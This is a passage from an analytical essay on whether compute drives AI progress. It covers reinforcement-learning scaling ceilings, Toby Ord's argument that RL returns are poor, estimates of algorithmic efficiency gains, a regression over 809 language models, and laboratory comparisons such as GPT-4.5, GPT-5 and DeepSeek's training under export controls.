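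This failure of prediction doesn't always mean that compute failed to help. A sudden jump counts as irregular even though the larger model is better, and at least one task seemed to have no trend only because the models were too similar. The two studies' results also differ partly because the Apple team used one recipe, popular tests and runs that had already risen above chance, while Lourie and colleagues included tasks that small models could barely do. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if their training data is the same. Loss is therefore a useful guide to ability within one laboratory's series of models, but a much poorer one for comparing models trained on different data.

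### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Since 2024, laboratories have put growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, which follows a model's initial training on text (pre-training). The model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, and learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. For its R1-Zero model, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

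Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematical problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured how often the model solved them. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

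R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ˢ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s = 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe in one comparison, the model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times M and 99% at ten times M. After that, even a thousandfold increase in compute could add no more than the remaining 1%.

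The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. But the curve's ceiling applies only to a fixed model, recipe and set of training problems. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, though early progress was slower. A larger model surpassed the small one's results with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning. To improve further, a laboratory near the ceiling has to change something besides the length of training, although one option, a larger model, also takes compute.

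It is still hard to tell how close a given run is to its ceiling, because most runs end long before the S-shaped curve would flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both that curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted very well, although the line has no ceiling. Predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in programming and planning.

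### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

In November 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argued that developers would soon be unable to afford further gains from reinforcement learning. He used charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. His calculation has four steps:

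1. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to reason about each problem, its score rose from about 20% to 80%.
2. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute.
3. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times the compute at run time to match such a step.
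4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as run-time reasoning. Matching one generation would therefore take about 1,000,000 times the compute.

The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because laboratories had been using very little compute for it. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of training, making it ten times larger raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. A millionfold increase from there would require xAI to replace every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size.

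Ord considers longer reasoning a different kind of improvement. It gives a model more time for each problem without making it more intelligent, and it requires extra compute for every answer. Suppose Chinchilla needs 100 tokens for an answer, or 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Reasoning 1,000 times as long would take 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer, while training with 100 times the compute would take an extra 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP once. By the estimate in step 3, both give about the same improvement. Longer reasoning therefore uses less total compute until the model has given roughly four billion answers. It suits someone with a single difficult theorem to prove, but might not suit a company with hundreds of millions of users.

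### How strong is the argument?

Ord's evidence is thin, as he partly acknowledges. He calls the comparison with GPT generations an educated guess. OpenAI's training charts cover one competition, and the company removed the absolute amounts of compute from the o1 charts. Ord finds the same pattern between o3 and GPT-5, but only if GPT-5 used ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which OpenAI had not confirmed. His rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more over six orders of magnitude.

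Developers also don't have to repeat the same method a million times over. They have strong commercial reasons to find better ones, and the experiments by Khatri and colleagues show how much room for improvement there was in 2025. This is a convincing reply to the prediction that progress must stop. It doesn't support the sufficiency claim, because it relies on improved methods, and the ceiling in those experiments supports Ord's view of what happens without such improvements.

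The different uses of compute can also strengthen each other. Krajewski and colleagues measured how many programming problems models solved when allowed several attempts at each, and found that extra attempts helped more if the model had used more training compute. Training and reasoning are substitutes in Ord's exchange rates, but a laboratory that increases both may do better than those rates suggest. Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to recognise the right answer, such as running tests on code. Business strategies are harder to check because a company can't try a hundred of them to see which one works.

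According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), a Stanford panel found in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits. The scaling laws have implied diminishing returns since 2020, so higher costs for each gain would be consistent with them. Large models would depart from the laws if they performed worse than the curves predict.

### Which claims the experiments support

Training experiments partly support the claim that compute is the main driver of AI progress. When the training method is fixed and there is enough fresh text, the loss has kept falling as compute increased by many orders of magnitude, so more compute could account for much of the progress. The experiments can't show how much it did account for, because laboratories also kept changing their training methods. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, for instance, counts as algorithmic progress.

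The evidence for the necessity claim is weak, because a scaling law gives the compute that one training recipe needs to reach a certain loss, and another recipe may need less. The evidence for the sufficiency claim is weaker still, because nobody knows what loss would correspond to human-level ability, or whether any would. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at guessing the next token than even small language models, though those models could do hardly any of the work that people do.

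The way researchers ran these experiments supports the research-bottleneck claim more than the curves do. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better in small runs can turn out worse in large ones, so a group without large machines may pick the wrong method. Their study would have taken almost six years on eight GPUs. Scaling laws reduce this disadvantage because they let researchers judge a method from the early part of a run. Some discoveries also need hardly any compute; Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, corrected the field's best-known formula without training any models.

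## Separating the gains from compute and from better algorithms

Training experiments hold the method fixed, but a laboratory that releases a new model has usually changed both its methods and the amount of compute. Sometimes the two effects are easy to tell apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI post by Anson Ho, the newer model does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU's exam questions, so its advantage must come from better methods or better data.

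Most comparisons are harder to interpret. On a more difficult version of the same test, Meta's Llama 2 of July 2023 scored 30% after an adjustment for lucky guesses, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025 scored 85%. GPT-4.5 probably used hundreds or thousands of times as much training compute, but researchers also had 19 more months to improve their methods. The claim that compute is the main driver of progress depends on how much of this kind of difference came from compute.

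### Compute-equivalent gains

Researchers compare training methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same result. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10²³, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, because it needs one fifth of the compute. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by this gain, which is how much compute the old method would have needed to match the model.

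"Method" here usually means everything except the amount of compute, including the design of the network, the training algorithm, the balance between parameters and tokens, and often the choice of training text. The gain from a new method can depend on the amount of compute, C, since the method might help large models more than small ones. Until recently, most studies assumed that the gain was the same at every C.

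The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to trace this gain to particular inventions, put the growth in compute over the same period at seven factors of ten. The 22,000-fold gain from methods is about 4.3 factors of ten. Measured in factors of ten, compute therefore supplied about 62% of the growth in effective compute and better methods supplied 38%. Ho and colleagues also concluded that methods had mattered less than compute.

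### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ so much

Tests become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to follow progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F in this way:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

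The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so differences in capability should reflect compute. The average was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year. Better methods therefore had the same effect each year as multiplying compute by:

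e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This result is very sensitive to k, which was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. If b rises by 0.3 per year, a k of 0.20 gives a 4.5-fold yearly gain and a k of 0.12 gives a 12-fold gain. A lower k also makes b rise faster, because compute then accounts for less of the improvement in the formula. The overall plausible range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain per year. The researchers could not explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1.

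By the same numbers, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units per year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3, slightly more than half. But the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total, so on this evidence either compute or methods could have contributed more.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures for 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, the author identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to show how fast the necessary compute fell. The median line gave a 16-fold gain per year. An average weighted towards the lines the author trusted most gave about 60-fold, which means the necessary compute halved every two months. The author forecast a 20-fold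 gain for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

These figures measure how quickly small models match scores that larger ones have already achieved. Developers of small models can use a larger model as a teacher, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example in Ho's post, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. By this measure the gain is more than 30-fold, but DistilBERT also depended on the compute used to train its teacher. A laboratory trying to build the world's most capable model has no better model to learn from, so it cannot expect the same reduction in compute.

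Ho's post lists further problems. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Laboratories often keep their training compute secret, so many trend lines are based on a few guesses. Developers may also train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes their methods look better than they are. The economist Parker Whitfill criticised the 2024 estimate for assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. He calculated that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one. Ho called the objection potentially devastating for his own paper.

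His best guess for all stages of training is nevertheless a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. He finds it suspicious that this would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two networks do not look different enough to explain such a gain.

Better training data may account for part of the gain credited to algorithms. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Llama 2 probably knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Developers have replaced much of their raw web text with text that they filtered, paid people to write or generated with other models. Two companies that supply such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenues of around $1 billion. If Beren is right, much of the "algorithmic" gain comes from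 better data. That gain still counts against the claim that compute is the main driver of progress, except where developers used large models to write the text.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the contributions directly. Neil Thompson also led the study of chess, Go and weather forecasting described earlier. The team collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They calculated each model's compute from the 6ND rule and fitted this equation:

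ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

- y is the score, adjusted for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, or log-odds for short.
- C is the training compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 30% to 49%.
- "Period" is the same for all models released in one of three periods. It measures progress that developers share.
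- "Developer" is the same for all models from one company. It measures the company's "secret sauce", such as better data or engineering.
- "Model" is whatever the rest of the equation fails to explain.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it to factors of ten in compute. The shared effect between the first and last periods was 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in late 2024 could therefore match a model from early 2023 with about 7.5 times less compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly gain was around 3.4-fold, close to the 2024 estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other similar estimates, including Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold.

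Developers differed much more than this. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within one company, after an adjustment for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, it got 186 times as much. Some of these models were probably specialised, and some experiments probably turned out badly.

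Mertens and colleagues then used the equation to explain both the rise in the best score from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 and the fall in the size of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
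| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Change in score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

Compute for the best models grew almost 5,000-fold, which alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. But GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size, which cancelled part of the gain. In a related calculation, the researchers attributed 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They summarise compute's share at the frontier as 80–90%.

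In the second column, Minitron scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with 50 times less compute, but this comparison exaggerates the efficiency of Minitron's method. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left, with the larger model as its teacher, and the regression counts only the compute used for retraining. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, more than five times as much as Flan-UL2. It would be unfair to attribute all of that compute to Minitron, because Nvidia can reuse the larger model to make many smaller ones.

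### A third of the variation, but most of the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Adding release period and developer to the equation still leaves about 47% unexplained. This is consistent with the result for the frontier, because how much compute explains depends on how widely it varies among the models compared. In the same way, age explains little of the difference in height between pupils in one school class, but most of the difference between a toddler and a teenager.

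For two models that differ tenfold in compute, the expected difference in log-odds is 0.79. A 41-fold difference in efficiency, which can occur within a single company, corresponds to a difference of 1.27, so the model with less compute can easily perform better if it came from a better method or a luckier experiment. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, compute accounted for a difference of 2.9, which no plausible difference in efficiency could have outweighed.

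The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Many are variants that hobbyists and small companies made from someone else's base model, and the 770 models on the main leaderboard descend from 211 base models. The data list each variant with the same training compute as its base, so compute cannot explain why two variants of the same base score differently. When Mertens and colleagues restricted the analysis to 122 models from major developers, the share that compute explains rose to 45%.

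### How far to trust the frontier result

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The study's figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of models when developers keep it secret. This figure is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model from a company with one of the world's largest clusters, so it may well be too high. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, still most of the total rise of 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute estimates came from this website, and compute remained the largest contributor.

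A more serious doubt concerns the figure of 0.79, which is an average over models of very different sizes. For the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5, or roughly 70%. Compute would remain the main contributor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. (If the website overestimated the compute of the largest models, this would itself have lowered the figure of 0.47, so the two corrections shouldn't be combined.)

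The data also end in March 2025 and mostly concern a single test. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When these models were included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Because reasoning models have become standard, the 80–90% figure may not apply to the period after the study.

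A newer study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), covers part of that period, with about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and six tests. The researchers estimated the upper limit that models approach at each level of pre-training compute, rather than the average score. Limits fitted to older models also held for newer ones on four of the six tests, with an error below 2%. If the limit for a given amount of compute stays the same, a developer needs more compute to exceed it, which supports the main-driver claim for those four tests. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit. Mathematics is also the field with the most checkable problems for reinforcement learning, so newer methods probably helped most there.

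### Removing inventions one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues reasoned that if methods really became 22,000 times as efficient, it should be possible to name the inventions responsible. They took a small, modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a procedure known as ablation. For each change, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

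The components included the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input, the way the network keeps track of word order, and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters). Most gains were less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 times the efficiency of an older type of network, but because the improvements overlapped, a network with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient.

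The researchers then added estimates from other studies for changes they had not tested. These were a twofold gain for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

Getting from 76 to 22,000 takes another factor of about 290. Either the 2024 estimate was far too high, or something was missing from the experiments.

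### The Transformer's growing advantage

The missing factor could come from inventions whose benefit grows with compute. Before 2017, the leading language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to squeeze everything it remembers into a fixed set of numbers, while a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and compared their reducible loss:

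1. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer.
2. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much.
3. For the Transformer, reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093). Going from 3.4 to 2.5 therefore takes (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27, times as much compute.
4. Because the gap widened from 7.9 to 29, the LSTM must have needed 27 × 29/7.9, or about 100, times as much for the same improvement.

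A researcher who compared the two designs only at the smaller scale would have missed most of the Transformer's advantage. By contrast, changes made to the Transformer after 2017 together improved its efficiency by about the same factor at every size.

The second invention whose benefit grows with scale is the Chinchilla correction to Kaplan's formulas. The old and new formulas lead to similar models at small scales but increasingly different ones at large scales, so the correction saves more compute as scale increases.

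Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. Together they multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 estimate is 6.5 times larger. The researchers think the difference could come from better data, inventions they did not test or errors in their own trends.

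### How much of this is extrapolation?

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Chinchilla has about 2,400 times as many. The models were also very weak. Their total losses, including the irreducible loss of 1.9, were 5.3 and 4.4, so they typically gave the right next token a probability of 0.5% or 1.2%. The 352-fold gain comes from extrapolating the lines across about five more orders of magnitude of compute, and nobody has trained an LSTM of that size to check it.

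A small error in the slope of a line becomes a large error when the line is extended this far. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, and the two main changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's formulas, which is uncertain for many models.

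Ho finds the result persuasive but is reluctant to rely on one paper. He also notes that in the year before his post, models improved without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than inventions that need scale can.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives some independent support to the laboratory finding by Gundlach and colleagues that gains grow with scale. Mertens and colleagues published separate results for the smaller and larger halves of the major developers' models. Shared progress was equivalent to using about 1.7 times as much compute for the smaller models and 51 times as much for the larger ones. With only 61 models in each half, both estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the smaller models is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

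### Progress without new ideas

If the benefit of a method grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise every year even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that all use the same methods, with training compute growing at its historical rate. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% per year, because each new model is larger and the Transformer's advantage grows with size. But they are always twice as efficient as a simpler Transformer, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

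Some of what the 2024 study counted as better methods may therefore be due to growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a small experiment by today's standards. At the rate of Moore's law, chips improve 32-fold in ten years. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that methods improve about 1.6-fold per year when the data and model size stay fixed.

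Small laboratories then benefit less than large ones from the same published ideas. They are also less likely to recognise a good idea, because small tests can be misleading. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a team at the University of Chicago, similarly reports that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and confirm, based on a review of past inventions and the team's own small tests. Both findings support the research-bottleneck claim as well as the main-driver claim.

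### Did scaling shape the methods?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past improvements favoured large models. But they suggest that this may reflect the laboratories' choices more than the nature of algorithms. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well with more compute and had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small machine. They also had no reason to look for methods that would help only on machines far larger than they could afford, and no way to confirm that such methods worked.

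If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to improve small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If they succeeded, the slow progress at small scale that Gundlach and colleagues measured would be a poor guide to what is possible.

The reply is plausible, because companies direct research towards whatever is scarce or profitable, but it is hard to test, because training compute has grown throughout the period for which we have data. Efficient small models such as Minitron offer at most limited support for it. Companies have put a lot of work into such models because they want them to be cheap to run, but developers often rely on a larger teacher model to get these results, and a world with fixed compute could not keep supplying larger teachers. The argument shows that past dependence on scale need not continue, so it weakens forecasts more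 than it weakens the main-driver claim, which is about past gains.

### Why the split has no single answer

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show what goes wrong when researchers try to divide the gains between compute and better methods. Let T be the training compute and A the quality of the methods, and suppose both rise from 10 to 100.

In the first formula, capability is A × T, and it rises from 100 to 10,000. Each change multiplies capability by ten, whichever comes first, so compute and methods contribute equally.

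In the second formula, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. Better methods now help only if there is enough compute to use them. Capability again rises from 100 to 10,000, but the credit depends on the order:

- If compute rises first, capability goes from 100 to 1,000. Better methods then raise it to 10,000. Each change has multiplied capability by ten.
- If methods improve first, capability stays at 100. More compute then raises it to 10,000, so compute appears to have done everything.

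The starting point and the end point are the same in both cases, so learning more about them would not tell us which division is correct.

In the LSTM experiment, the share of the gain attributed to compute depends on which change is counted first. Based on the measured gains, replacing the LSTM that has a reducible loss of 3.4 with a Transformer and using 100 times as much compute lowers the loss to about 1.83. If the compute comes first, it lowers the loss to 2.5, and in proportional terms each change accounts for about half of the total reduction. If the Transformer comes first, it lowers the loss only to 2.8, and compute accounts for almost 70%. The regression by Mertens and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that a better method has the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. Their 80–90% figure therefore depends on an assumption that the LSTM experiment gives reason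 to doubt.

If researchers had had the methods of 2023 but very little compute, their efficiency gain would have been less than 100-fold instead of thousands-fold, by the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues. If that is right, most of the progress in language models could not have happened without larger machines, which is a strong version of the main-driver claim. If they had had the compute of 2023 but only LSTMs, a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have achieved no more than a Transformer does with about 4 × 10¹⁹. Staying with LSTMs would therefore also have prevented much of the progress, so the main-driver claim is wrong if it means that methods contributed little.

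Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow if compute stops growing, because progress would then depend on better methods alone. If many of those methods need scale to be useful, their contribution would shrink too, and progress would slow by more than compute's share of past gains suggests.

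## Laboratories with more and with less compute

Some laboratories have greatly enlarged their training runs, while others have had to work with few chips. Comparing their results can help test the compute-bottleneck thesis, but no laboratory changed only its compute, so other differences also affect each comparison.

### GPT-4.5: ten times the compute

OpenAI called GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, its largest model yet but didn't publish the training compute. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts it at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regression on 809 models used a figure 20 times higher. With tmychow's figure, compute would explain about three quarters of the rise in the best score. No single OpenAI cluster was large enough to train the model, so the team had to spread the training over several, according to the company's chief system architect,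 quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, its predecessor for everyday use, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before it answers:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
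| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on every test, so the larger run improved the model, although OpenAI had also changed the network's design and training methods. tmychow checked whether the improvement was as large as the extra compute should have produced, using eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes. Meta had released them within eight months, too short a time for methods to change much. GPT-4.5 did as well as or better than a trend fitted to those models predicts for ten times the compute.

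GPT-4.5 disappointed because of its price and how it compared with o3-mini. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, according to *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, while the reasoning model o3 later cost $2. In April 2025, less than two months after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) had already reported at the launch that pre-training was bringing diminishing returns. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster.

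GPT-4.5 therefore fits the scaling laws but counts against a simple version of the claim that compute is the main driver of progress. Ten times the compute had roughly the effect expected from earlier models, but in mathematics and programming a new training method achieved more for much less money.

### GPT-5: a better model from a smaller run

Training compute grew a hundredfold between earlier GPT generations, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why with a rough example. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on later training, new reasoning methods could produce an equally good model with the same $2 million of later training but only $20 million of pre-training.

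OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked both the time and the spare compute. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt huge numbers of problems, and each attempt takes longer with a larger model. The methods also needed a lot of testing and specially prepared problems, and competitors were catching up.

OpenAI put the compute it saved on the final run to other uses. Epoch AI estimates from press reports on OpenAI's finances that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The $200 million in the example is 4% of the 2024 figure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than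 developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less. This counts against judging a laboratory by its largest training run, but it fits the research-bottleneck claim well.

Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale, along with estimates of training compute:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
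| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out half a year after Grok 4 and scored about as high with less than an eightieth of the training compute. The scores of the last four models are too uncertain to rank them, and Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The estimates also leave out the compute used to generate any training data with other models. But the estimated ratio would have to be off by a factor of more than 80 for Kimi K2.5 to have used as much training compute as Grok 4.

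### The undisclosed models of 2026

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, because the easy gains from reasoning methods would run out and new data centres were opening. Outsiders can hardly check such predictions, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the size of their leading models or the compute used to train them. Epoch AI's table has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored between 156 and 158. The rise of six to eight points since GPT-5 could come from larger runs, longer reinforcement learning, better data or all of these.

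Chinese developers disclose somewhat more. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company wrote that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from scaling up post-training, the stage after the initial training on text (pre-training). The model therefore improved without a new large pre-training run, but the extra post-training still took additional compute.

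### DeepSeek under export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. A year after the first ban, the US government banned the sale of the H800 to China too.

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. Its engineers reduced the damage from the slow connections by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

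6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's report on V3 gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rent of $2 per hour. The report says that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the full cost of creating the model. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and had spent some $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the cost of the final run. DeepSeek has not confirmed those figures. The $5.6 million should be compared with the $200 million in Epoch AI's example for GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's billions for research with the cost of DeepSeek's hardware and staff.

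R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, appeared in January 2025 and solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, about the same as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses ten times as much for o1. DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing from o1 that the approach worked.

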